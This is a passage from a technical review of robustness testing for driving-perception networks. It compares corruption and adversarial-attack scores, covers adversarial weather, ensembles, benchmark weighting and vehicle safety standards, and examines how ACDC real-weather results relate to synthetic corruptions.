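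Outside the altered squares, the 14 networks rank in a similar order in severe snow and severe noise, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Inside the squares, the correlation is only 0.08. The scores inside the snowy squares are close together, so small differences can change that ranking, but it clearly gives little guidance on which network handles noise best. A network's ability to keep damage from affecting the rest of the image seems fairly general, at least for these two corruptions, whereas its accuracy inside the damaged area depends on the kind of damage.

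### Attacking a small square

For the attack tests, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues let an optimiser change only a small square at the centre of the image, altering each pixel value by at most 16 or 32 grey levels. A square of 100 by 100 pixels covers about 0.5% of a full-size Cityscapes image and a larger share of the smaller images used here. They measured only A_out, since any network has almost zero accuracy inside an attacked area. The optimiser adds faint changes to the recorded image, so the tests do not cover printed stickers or posters.

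It is hard for a single attack to make the network mislabel all the pixels outside the square, because changes that work on road may have little effect on sky or cars. In one example, the team aimed separate attacks at road, sky and cars and got three quite different masks. An attack aimed at all classes produced a mask much like the road mask, possibly because road covers most of the image.

The team therefore attacked each image several times. The first attack tries to fool every pixel that the network labels correctly in the clean image. The program then removes the pixels that the attack has fooled from the list of targets, and the second attack concentrates on those that remain. After K attacks, a pixel counts as correct only if the network labelled it correctly every time:

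A_cum = (1/(N − S)) × Σ (1 − Mᵢ) × [pixel i is correct under all K attacks]

Three 50-step attacks on a 100-by-100 square reduce SegFormer's accuracy outside the square from 0.73 to 0.25 with a perturbation budget of 16 grey levels, and to 0.17 with a budget of 32. DeepLabv3-ResNet is much more robust to these attacks, although noise degraded it badly. The paper concludes that transformers do better under corruption and convolutional networks do better under attack.

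The score of 0.73 is well below the clean scores of both SegFormers in the table above, 79.3% and 80.9%. Leaving out a small square at the centre is unlikely to lower the score by six points or more, so the team may have used different image sizes or settings for the two tests. The drops in accuracy are therefore easier to compare than the scores.

### Does the reversal depend on the scoring?

The attack score counts a pixel as wrong if any of the attacks makes the network misclassify it, while the corruption score averages errors across corruptions. Suppose each of three attacks makes the network misclassify 30% of the pixels. If the attacks affect the same pixels, the cumulative accuracy is 70%. If they affect different pixels, it is 10%, even though the network never gets more than 30% wrong in any single image. The 10% is the share of pixels classified correctly under all three attacks,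 not the accuracy of any mask that a vehicle would receive.

This way of scoring affects SegFormer more than most of the other networks. With a 200-by-200-pixel square and a budget of 16 grey levels, SegFormer loses about 60% of its accuracy outside the square after one attack and about 95% after five. From a starting accuracy of 0.73, this would leave about 0.29 after one attack and 0.04 after five. The team finds the increase particularly large for the transformers and for PSPNet.

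SegFormer already does badly under a single attack, which is an ordinary adversarial test without cumulative scoring. Adding up failures can only lower a score, so DeepLabv3-ResNet must score at least as high under each single attack as it does cumulatively. The reversal between these two networks therefore probably doesn't depend on the cumulative scoring, though that scoring makes it look larger.

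The noise at severity 5 is also far stronger than the attack, and it covers half of the image at random positions, whereas the attack changes only one central square. To separate these factors, the team could have put random noise into the same central square. SegFormer would presumably have been almost unaffected, which would have confirmed that the optimiser's search causes the damage. The team could also have used the five runs of the noise test to compute a cumulative noise score, counting a pixel as correct only if it is classified correctly in all five. That score would be directly comparable to A_cum after five attacks.

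Raising the number of attack steps from 50 to 200 or 250 reduced the networks' accuracy further, so the published 50-step scores overstate their robustness. The team considers 50 steps enough for comparing networks, but earlier results with PSPNet give some reason for caution, because a longer attack changed which training method looked best.

### Is attention to blame?

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute the reversal to global attention, which lets distant image patches influence one another in a transformer. If noise covers some patches, the network can give more weight to the clean ones. But the same connections let an attacker who controls a few patches affect how the network processes the rest of the image. A convolutional network mostly combines nearby pixels, so a change at the centre has less effect on the edges.

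The PSPNet results support the idea that how much of the image a network uses matters more than whether it is convolutional or a transformer. PSPNet is convolutional, but it summarises features over large areas of the image to judge the context. A 200-by-200 square greatly reduces its accuracy, and in one example the third attack disrupts the entire mask. Moving the square from the centre to the bottom-left corner reduces the relative loss of accuracy by only about 0.06 for PSPNet and 0.05 for BiSeNet-ResNet101. The square's position also makes little difference to the SegFormers.

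These results don't isolate attention as the cause, because the networks also differ in size, age and training. Switching off or restricting attention in a single network would be a more direct test. The study also included only two transformers, both small versions of SegFormer. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that SegFormer with a large backbone was somewhat robust to ℓ2 attacks on whole images, so the weakness might be smaller in the larger SegFormer-B5.

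The detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* offers a closer comparison because it tests the same object detector with different backbones. The detector was relatively robust to attack with a Swin transformer backbone but among the weakest with a ConvNeXt backbone. (The text names this detector as TOOD, but the paper's list of models gives that pair of backbones to RTMDet.) Across all the detectors, transformer backbones had a marginal advantage under attack and a clear one under corruption. The small-square attacks would suggest the opposite, but the attacks in this benchmark covered the whole image. An attacker who can change every pixel does not need attention to spread the damage, so a transformer's long-range attention may be a special weakness only when the attack is local.

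### Mixing two networks

If convolutional networks and transformers fail in different tests, averaging their outputs might give some protection in both. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried this with eight pairs, combining each of four convolutional networks with each SegFormer. At every pixel, the mixed network g averages the class probabilities:

g = γ × f₁ + (1 − γ) × f₂

Here f₁ is the convolutional network, chosen for its robustness to attack, and f₂ is the SegFormer, chosen for its robustness to corruption. The team compared the mixture with SegFormer in noise and with the convolutional network under attack:

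Noise loss = (A_in(f₂) − A_in(g)) / A_in(f₂)

Attack loss = (A_out(f₁) − A_out(g)) / A_out(f₁)

A loss of zero means the mixture is as good as the stronger of its two members in that test. To measure the attack loss, the team ran five attacks with a budget of 16 grey levels against the mixture itself. An attack computed for only one of the two networks could make the mixture look safer than it is.

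According to the paper, a γ of 0.4 removes much of the performance loss from noise while largely preserving robustness to attack, especially when the convolutional network is a DeepLabv3. With a well-chosen γ, the mixture is also more accurate on clean images than either network alone.

The text and the formula are inconsistent about what γ does. According to the text, a larger γ makes the mixture more robust to noise and more vulnerable to attack. In the formula, a larger γ gives more weight to the convolutional network, which should have the opposite effect. At γ = 1 the mixture is f₁, and its attack loss is zero. If the formula is right, the recommended mixture is 40% convolutional network and 60% SegFormer. If the text describes the plots correctly, the plotted γ is SegFormer's weight, and the shares are reversed. The conference-style preprint and the version in the journal *Pattern Recognition*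 contain the same mismatch, so anyone using the method would have to check the code or try both mixtures.

The noise loss is also a favourable measure for this remedy because it covers only Gaussian noise inside the altered squares, where SegFormer has its clearest lead. In the snowy squares, DeepLabv3-MobileNet is more accurate than either SegFormer, so adding a SegFormer may bring little benefit there. The mixture also requires running two networks on every frame, which puts a considerable load on a car's hardware.

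### Does training for one test help with the other?

Comparing trained networks doesn't show why some are more robust than others. Adversarial training is a more direct way to test whether the two kinds of robustness are linked. If training a network to resist attacks also makes it perform better in noise or fog, the two kinds at least partly share a cause.

The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from image classifiers. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with many common corruptions but not with fog or low contrast. Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*, also found that adversarial training made classifiers worse on fog and low contrast, which fits the frequency analysis described earlier.

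The result was more favourable for adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also encourages a network to give similar raw scores to a clean image and its attacked copy. Kamann and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding that it increased robustness to both adversarial and common perturbations. Such an average over many corruptions can hide a loss in fog, because fog is only one of them and several others resemble random noise.

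*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports scores for adversarially trained segmentation networks on clean and attacked images, but not on corrupted ones. Existing results allow a rough estimate for road scenes. Halmosi and colleagues found that PSPNet scored 66.3% on clean Cityscapes images after ordinary training and 31.2% after training entirely on SegPGD images. Kamann and Rother found that an ordinarily trained DeepLabv3+ kept about 82% of its clean score in simulated fog and 19% in Gaussian noise. If the ordinary PSPNet lost the same proportions, it would score about 54% in fog and 13% in noise.

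The adversarially trained PSPNet scores only 31.2% in clear air, so it could not match 54% in fog unless fog improved its score. In noise it would have the higher score if it kept more than about 40% of its clean score, which is plausible given what adversarial training does for classifiers. The estimate combines different networks and image sizes, so only the large gap in fog is informative. On these figures, a manufacturer that chose the adversarially trained network for its attack score would get a much worse network for fog and possibly a better one for a noisy sensor.

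The loss of clean accuracy accounts for most of that gap. Croce and colleagues' method starts from an adversarially trained backbone. If it worked as well on Cityscapes as on PASCAL VOC, the ceiling of 31.2% would disappear. The result in fog would then depend on whether segmentation networks share the weakness that Ford, Rusak and their colleagues found in classifiers. Testing this would require two networks with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy, only one of them adversarially trained, scored on each corruption separately.

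## How benchmarks combine the two kinds of test

A benchmark with both corruptions and attacks can report two sets of scores, pool them into one average, or merge the tests by letting an optimiser control simulated weather. The choice can change which network looks best.

### Separate scores

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety2Drive*, describe 70 driving situations for the CARLA simulator, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car cutting in. Software can add corruptions or attacks to the camera images and lidar data in each situation. The corruptions include weather, sensor noise and effects on single objects, such as motion blur or missing lidar points. (The paper counts 20 types but names 16.)

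The experiments test car and lane detectors rather than segmentation networks. The next table compares YoloV5, which finds cars in camera images, with PointPillars, which finds them in lidar data. Each figure is average precision, from 0 to 1, averaged over the six situations that appear in both the corruption and attack results. The corruptions are at severity 3.

| Condition | YoloV5 (camera) | PointPillars (lidar) |
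|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Snow | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Fog | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| PGD attack | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| FGSM attack | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Snow seems to reduce the camera detector's performance more than attacks do, while attacks seem to reduce the lidar detector's performance more than any weather does. But snow at severity 3 and an attack budget aren't measured on a common scale, so a different choice of strengths could reverse either result. The attacks may also have been weak, since PGD did much less damage to YoloV5 than one-step FGSM. The description of the experiments omits both the attack budget and the number of steps.

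Separate scores preserve details that an average hides. In the simulator, a patch attack reduced YoloV5's score from 0.84 to 0.38 with oncoming traffic but had no effect during right turns. A camouflage pattern reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.49 during right turns but hardly changed it with oncoming traffic. Averaged over eight situations, the two attacks look almost equally harmful, with scores of 0.72 and 0.74.

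*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also plots results separately for each corruption and for FGSM, using the segmentation networks DeepLabv3+ and SegFormer. Training on style-transferred images made the networks more robust to FGSM and to some of the corruptions. Since FGSM takes only one step, the improvement against it might not hold for a stronger attack.

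### One pool of corruptions and attacks

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, treat attacks and corruptions as examples of the same problem. They work with networks that combine the images from six cameras into a map of the scene from above and mark which parts of it contain vehicles. RESBev is an add-on that repairs the network's internal features when the images are damaged. It first predicts the current features from those of the previous moment and the car's own movement. It then looks in the current, possibly damaged, features for information that fits the prediction:

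repaired features = prediction + α × information retrieved from the current images

The network learns the value of α, which lies between 0 and 1 and should be low when the current images are unreliable.

The team trained RESBev on FGSM, PGD, fog, excessive brightness and lost frames, in which one camera's image replaces another's. They then tested it on five types of damage absent from its training: snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method. The next table gives the IoU (%) for vehicles on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, averaged over three severities.

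| Network | Clean | Trained types, without RESBev | Trained types, with RESBev | New types, without RESBev | New types, with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.0 | 29.0 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 15.5 | 32.8 | 16.0 | 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 16.1 | 31.6 | 14.0 | 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 24.6 | 39.5 |

RESBev does as well on the new types as on the ones it trained on, and it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images. But the experiments don't include a version trained only on attacks or only on natural corruptions, so they can't show whether training on attacks helped in snow, or whether training on fog helped against attacks.

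The detailed results also raise doubts. With RESBev, SimpleBEV scores between 33.6% and 33.9% for all seven natural corruptions at all three severities, whether one camera has failed or four. This would make sense if the add-on made little use of the current images and relied mostly on its prediction, and the predictor alone does achieve 30.1 of the 32.8 percentage points scored on the trained types. But LSS with RESBev lost only about 2% of its score when every frame in a 50-frame sequence was damaged, even though a prediction from 50 frames earlier could hardly locate the cars now on the road. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor cannot predict a car that suddenly drives into view. Missing such a car is the kind of error that matters most for braking.

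The scores without RESBev are also odd. The mildest darkness setting multiplies brightness by 0.85, a small change in exposure, but SimpleBEV's score falls from 55.7% to 21.0%. The next two settings, 0.325 and 0.3, are almost identical, but SimpleBEV scores 16.3% on the first and 11.6% on the second.

The attack results need the most caution. Zhuo and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attacks with RESBev attached to the network. If they attacked only the original network, the perturbations were not designed to defeat RESBev. SimpleBEV with RESBev also scores higher as the PGD budget grows (30.8% at one grey level, 31.7% at two and 32.4% at four), which is a sign that the attack was poorly targeted. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a thorough attack would not become less effective.

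### Weather chosen by an optimiser

Adversarial weather combines the two tests in a single image. The changes look like snow or rain, but an optimiser chooses the position or colour of the flakes or drops.

Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, developed such an attack on optical flow networks, which estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames. They place 3,000 snowflakes at random positions in the three-dimensional scene and work out how each would appear to the camera in both frames. Distant flakes look smaller, and a flake behind an object disappears. The visibility of a flake is

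V = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d − D)))

where d is its distance from the camera and D is the distance of the scene at that pixel. V is close to 1 if the flake is in front of the object and close to 0 if it is behind. The parameter β sets how abruptly the flake vanishes. The team uses a lower value during optimisation than for the final images, because an abrupt change would give the optimiser little gradient to follow.

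The optimiser then adjusts the flakes' positions, colours and transparency to make the network report that nothing in the scene is moving. It minimises

Loss = distance between predicted and target motion + (α/n) × Σ ‖δⱼ‖² / dⱼ

where n is the number of flakes, δⱼ is how far flake j has moved from its random starting point, dⱼ is its distance from the camera, and α sets how heavily movement counts. (A second penalty of the same form limits changes to the flakes' motion between the frames.) Dividing by dⱼ lets distant flakes move further, because their movement is less visible in the image. According to Schmalfuss and colleagues, people can't distinguish the result from random snow.

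The next table shows how far, in pixels, the predicted motion changed on a standard set of animated film scenes. PCFA is an ordinary pixel attack with an ℓ2 limit on the size of the perturbation.

| Network | Random snow | Optimised snow | PCFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
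| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

FlowFormer, a transformer, is the most robust network in both kinds of snow and the least robust under the pixel attack. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks recognise individual flakes as small moving objects, while the others spread the flakes' motion over large areas of the image.

The networks' ranking in random snow correlates strongly with their ranking in optimised snow (rank correlation 0.94) but negatively with their ranking under PCFA (−0.49). Six networks are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the random test, which takes less compute, would have been enough to choose a network for optimised snow, while choosing by the pixel attack would have favoured the wrong ones. Optimising the snow also gave an estimate of how bad snow can get, and it more than doubled the damage for the three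 most accurate networks.

Adding random snow to half of one set of RAFT's training images also made the network more robust to optimised snow, whose effect fell from 9.93 to 3.76 pixels. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but the effect of random fog hardly changed, going from 3.54 to 3.52 pixels.

One objection to snow attacks is that nobody can control where snowflakes fall, and *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) raises the same point about rain. Schmalfuss and colleagues reply that their attack measures performance in the worst possible weather and isn't meant as a real threat. However, the worst arrangement of 3,000 flakes may be so unlikely that no car will ever encounter it.

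Raindrops on a lens can land by chance in positions that mislead a network. In *AdvRain* (2023), randomly placed drops reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 3%, whereas drops in optimised positions reduced it by 60%. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023) searched five-second videos of real drops for frames that fooled a classifier, and counted how often it found one. This comes closer to estimating risk, because the drops fell naturally and the search only selected among the resulting frames. As a compromise, *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a test framework for driver assistance, simulates drops that start either at random positions or in the image regions that matter most to the network, and then drift across the lens.

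Neither these studies nor the earlier weather attacks that Schmalfuss and colleagues list include a close equivalent for semantic segmentation. The nearest is the training method in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2022). An optimiser changes the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel to increase the segmentation loss, and the network then trains on both the original and the altered image. With three channels, the optimiser controls only six numbers, so it can change the brightness, contrast and colour cast but can't add snowflakes. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) attacks lidar segmentation with a generative network that keeps the altered data realistic, but it doesn't simulate weather.

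A segmentation version of the snow attack looks feasible. It would replace the motion error in the loss with a segmentation loss, and Cityscapes already provides the distance estimates it would need.

### How the score decides the winner

Suppose network A scores 60 under corruption and 2 under attack, while network B scores 50 and 25.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption only | 60 | 50 | A |
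| Plain average | 31 | 37.5 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 2 | 25 | B |
| 95% corruption, 5% attack | 57.1 | 48.75 | A |

Scoring on corruption alone assumes that attacks never happen, or that other security measures stop them. If the weights represent how often each condition occurs, as in the earlier formula for the failure rate in use, a plain average implies that attacks affect half the difficult images. Even a 5% weight on attacks implies one in twenty, far too many for an attack that requires access to the camera's data. A ranks first whenever corruption has more than about 70% of the weight.

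Weights can also reflect how much harm an error could cause. An attacker may choose to make the network miss a pedestrian, whereas noise may only blur the edge of a pavement. If attacks affect one difficult image in 1,000, B scores better only when errors under attack are weighted more than about 430 times as heavily as errors under corruption.

Taking the lower score assumes an opponent who knows the network and can always bring about its worst condition. Network A would still lose if it scored 100 under corruption, because only its lower score counts. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* avoids this by keeping separate minimums for attacks and corruptions.

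Fixed weights in a combined benchmark score suit weather tests better than adversarial tests, because the frequency of fog does not depend on how well a network handles it, whereas attacks may become more frequent if a network is known to be easy to fool.

In the RESBev results, the ranking of two models depends on how corruptions and attacks are weighted. Without the add-on, GaussianLSS averages 21.0% on fog, brightness and lost frames and 8.8% under FGSM and PGD, while SimpleBEV averages 17.5% and 12.6%. The overall average covers three corruptions and two attacks, which gives the attacks 40% of the weight, and GaussianLSS leads by 16.1% to 15.5%. If attacks and corruptions counted equally, SimpleBEV would lead by 15.0% to 14.9%. The average over the new types includes only one attack among five tests, which halves the attacks' weight without any change in driving conditions.

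### Safety and cybersecurity standards

Vehicle standards assign the two risks to different processes, so they do not require a common weight for them. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from inadequate specification or performance, such as a network missing a pedestrian in glare. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats.

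Attacks come under ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. They also come under UN Regulation 155, which requires a cybersecurity management system for approval of new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. Engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it would take. They don't need to know how often the attack will occur. An attack that alters pixels in every camera frame could rank low on feasibility even if it always defeats the network.

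Whether a failure belongs in the safety analysis or the cybersecurity analysis depends on its cause rather than the test method. If an optimiser finds a pattern of raindrops that makes the network miss a pedestrian, the result belongs in the safety analysis, because rain could produce the pattern without an attacker. A sticker found to have the same effect belongs in the cybersecurity analysis. Pixel attacks that researchers use to study what a network has learned don't clearly belong in either.

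The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI components and covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. Its scope statement mentions neither weather nor attacks. According to its introduction, it extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, to AI systems. ISO lists no cybersecurity standard among the related documents there.

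Bad weather fits this framework more easily than attacks do. ISO's August 2024 draft has headings on data unlike the training data and on shifts in the data distribution, both of which would cover fog for a network trained in clear weather. Another heading, "Robust learning", could include adversarial training, but no heading mentions attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how to score a network either. Its introduction says that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Each manufacturer must instead make a safety argument for its own system, including why it chose its tests. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

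## Do test scores predict accuracy in real bad weather?

To check a robustness test against real conditions, researchers need labelled photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) introduced *ACDC*, the largest such set for semantic segmentation they knew of at the time.

### Photographing bad weather

The team drove in Switzerland for several days with a GoPro camera, mostly in towns but also on motorways and country roads. They kept the four conditions separate, so the foggy recordings, for example, come from daytime drives without rain or snow. For snow, they accepted both falling snow and snow on the ground. They used only the stretches where the condition was intense, to make the images as different as possible from clear daylight.

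ACDC contains 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night, all chosen from these recordings. The training set has 1,600 images, the validation set 406 and the test set 2,000, and no location appears in more than one set. The labels use the 19 Cityscapes classes, so anyone can score a Cityscapes-trained network on ACDC without changing the network.

Labelling is difficult when part of the scene is invisible. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match each bad-weather image with a clear one. An annotator first labelled only the pixels they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the original video to fill in the rest and correct mistakes. Each image took an average of 3.3 hours to label.

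The pixels that changed in the second step count towards mIoU, so a network can lose points for mislabelling a kerb that a person could not find in the same photograph. This matters most at night. On a variant of mIoU that rewards low confidence on these pixels, DeepLabv3+ scored 59.2% at night with equal confidence on every pixel. It would have scored 67.1% if its confidence had perfectly separated the clear pixels from the unclear ones.

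Earlier test sets were smaller or less reliable. Foggy Driving has 101 labelled images, Dark Zurich has 201 night images, and WildDash has 226 images of mixed conditions. Raincouver has 326 rainy images but only three classes. Sakaridis and colleagues found 1,346 images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness among the 10,000 labelled images of BDD100K, a large driving dataset, but considered their labels unreliable.

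ACDC is not a representative sample of winter driving. It leaves out light rain and thin mist on purpose, and it has no rainy nights. Converting an ACDC score into a failure rate on the road therefore requires separate data on how often each condition occurs.

### Scores on ACDC since 2021

The five Cityscapes-trained networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 33.1% and 43.7% on ACDC as a whole. Recent networks score much higher and, like those five, were not trained on ACDC. *Causal-Tune* (2025) filters out the lowest and highest frequencies in a network's internal features and averages 72.0% over the four conditions. SIFR, the method in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026), averages about 72.8%. The table gives mIoU (%) by condition.

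| Network | Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet (2021 test) | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| RefineNet (2021 test) | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Causal-Tune | Cityscapes | 81.3 | 56.2 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| SIFR | Cityscapes | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| HRNet (2021 test) | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the 2021 scores come from the test images while *Causal-Tune* describes using the 406 validation images.

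Most of the improvement seems to come from large pretrained backbones. In *Causal-Tune*'s comparison, networks with ResNet backbones average 46% to 49%, two newer transformers 61% and 66%, and networks built on DINOv2, a backbone pretrained on a very large image collection, 70% to 72%. That collection probably includes snowy streets and night scenes, so these networks may have had more exposure to bad weather than their Cityscapes training suggests. Progress has since been slow, as *SoMA* had already reached 71.7% in 2024.

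Night remains the hardest condition, even for networks trained on ACDC. *LiDSeg* (2026), a lightweight method, scores only 54.9% to 56.0% at night after training on all four conditions. *ICM* (2026) adapts a Cityscapes-trained network using ACDC images without their labels, and beats earlier methods of this kind by more than 1.9 points.

A network may segment pedestrians poorly in fog even when its overall score is good. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition. The fog network had an IoU of 53.5% on people, compared with 67.4% at night, 70.8% in rain and 78.2% in snow, although its mIoU was 9.5 points higher than the night network's. They attribute the low IoU on people to reduced contrast in fog and to the few pixels that distant people cover.

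A change that improves a network's score in one condition can also lower it in another. When *Causal-Tune* removed only the low frequencies from the features, the night score rose from 55.9% to 57.3%, but the fog score fell from 79.5% to 73.2%. A test that predicts accuracy in fog may therefore be little help in choosing a network for night driving.

### Do synthetic corruptions rank networks correctly?

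Agnihotri and colleagues made the most direct comparison between synthetic corruptions and real weather. They took networks trained only on Cityscapes and scored them on ACDC, then on the Cityscapes validation images after applying each of the 15 common corruptions to them. They used severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and 5 too strong. They don't state how many networks the correlations include, but they list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. They ran some of these at two crop sizes, so the plots may contain more than 26 points.

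The next table gives the correlations. The last two columns are rough calculations that treat the sample as 26 independent networks with normally distributed scores. Under that assumption, the chance that a test puts two randomly chosen networks in the right order is

P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Synthetic test | ACDC images | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in the right order (%) |
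|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59 |

A network's worst score across the 15 corruptions correlated slightly better with its ACDC score than its mean score did. Corruption scores and ACDC scores also correlated when measured by class-averaged accuracy (0.78 to 0.86) and pixel accuracy (0.69 to 0.77).

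Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions when comparing networks, and that researchers need not photograph bad weather. They also say that the proxy fails for some conditions. The table supports the second statement better than the first. For fog and night, the data are compatible with no correlation. The intervals understate the uncertainty because the 26 networks include six sizes of SegFormer and five of InternImage, which are likely to behave alike.

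Scores on the brightness corruption don't predict accuracy at night because the corruption only makes images brighter. The synthetic fog obscures near and far objects equally, which may be why scores on it are poor predictors of accuracy in real fog.

Frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the photograph, predicts accuracy in real fog better than synthetic fog does, and this is harder to explain. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may look similar to a network. This could also be a coincidence, because fifteen corruptions and four real conditions make 60 pairs, and some would correlate well by chance. Testing a new set of networks would show whether the result holds up.

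For snow, by contrast, the synthetic and ACDC scores agree surprisingly closely, even though the synthetic flakes look quite unlike the ACDC photographs, as Agnihotri and colleagues point out.

### Better networks may do better everywhere

A correlation of 0.759 doesn't prove that the corruptions measure anything specific to bad weather, because a network that is good on clean images may do well on both tests. The partial correlation used earlier for attacks and corruptions can remove this effect, but it requires the correlation of clean accuracy with each score, and Agnihotri and colleagues do not report those correlations.

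Suppose both were 0.7. The partial correlation would then be

(0.759 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.269 / 0.51 = 0.53

so the corruption scores would still add something to the clean scores, but much less than the headline figure suggests. The answer depends heavily on the assumed value. With 0.5 in place of 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.68. With 0.8 it is 0.33, and with 0.87 almost nothing remains.

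The available evidence conflicts on whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ACDC. HRNet scores 80.4% on Cityscapes, while the version of DeepLabv2 in the ACDC experiments scores 65.1% on the Cityscapes validation images, according to the supplement by Sakaridis and colleagues. On ACDC, however, DeepLabv2, the older network, scores 38.0% and HRNet scores 35.3%. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that networks such as HRNet have enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes.

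Across the six networks that Cai and colleagues scored on both datasets, the correlation between clean accuracy and ACDC accuracy is only 0.34. It rises to 0.99 without GSS, the network that generates its mask as a colour image, so one unusual network can determine whether clean accuracy looks like a poor predictor or a nearly perfect one. If 0.34 were typical and clean accuracy still had a correlation of 0.7 with the corruption scores, the partial correlation between the corruption scores and ACDC accuracy would be 0.78, and clean accuracy would explain none of their agreement.

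The clean scores of those six networks put 12 of 15 pairs (80%) in the right order for ACDC, compared with an estimated 77% for the mean corruption score in the table. The samples differ and one of them is tiny, so this doesn't show that clean accuracy is the better test. But Agnihotri and colleagues would have to report how well clean scores rank their own 26 networks before we could say that the corruption tests are worth running to predict accuracy in real bad weather.

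### The right order but the wrong drop

A test that ranks networks correctly can still mispredict how far their scores will drop. The next table gives an idea of how large the errors can be for DeepLabv3+. It compares the scores Kamann and Rother measured under synthetic corruptions, averaged over severities, with those Sakaridis and colleagues measured on ACDC. Both teams used networks trained on Cityscapes, though probably not identical versions.

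| Synthetic corruption | mIoU (%) | Real condition | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 64.1 | Fog | 45.7 |
| Snow | 18.8 | Snow | 42.0 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | Night | 25.0 |

The network scores 18 points higher in synthetic fog than in real fog, and 23 points lower in synthetic snow than in real snow. Snow has the highest correlation in Agnihotri and colleagues' results, so the corruption that ranks networks best can still fail to predict their scores. The gaps would change at another severity level, but an engineer could only find the level that matches ACDC by testing on ACDC.

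Part of the drop on ACDC also has nothing to do with weather, because the camera and streets differ from those in Cityscapes. In one of Sakaridis and colleagues' experiments, a DeepLabv3+ trained only on ACDC's 400 night images scored 58.5% in daytime fog, compared with 45.7% for a version trained on almost 3,000 daytime images from Cityscapes. They take this kind of result as a sign that what a network learns at night carries over well to other conditions. The ACDC-trained network may also have scored higher because its training images came from the same camera and from Swiss roads. If so, a synthetic corruption added to Cityscapes images could not reproduce the whole drop, however realistic it was.

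ACDC's matched photographs would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could add synthetic fog to the clear image of a street and compare the network's mask for it with its mask for the real foggy image of the same place, taken with the same model of camera. This would also show whether the network makes its mistakes in the same scenes under synthetic and real fog. The correlations in Agnihotri and colleagues' paper cannot show this, because they use only one average score per network and the two sets of images show different streets.

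All the networks in Agnihotri and colleagues' comparison learned segmentation from Cityscapes alone, so the correlation of 0.759 may not hold for networks trained on rain and snow. This matters because carmakers are unlikely to rely on networks trained only in fair weather. Training data can change how networks rank. Among four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained separately on Cityscapes and on ACDC, HRNet came last on ACDC after Cityscapes training and first after ACDC training, and only two of the six pairs kept their order. Agnihotri and colleagues also did not include any network built on DINOv2, the backbone behind the highest ACDC scores among Cityscapes-trained networks.

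### Attack scores and ACDC

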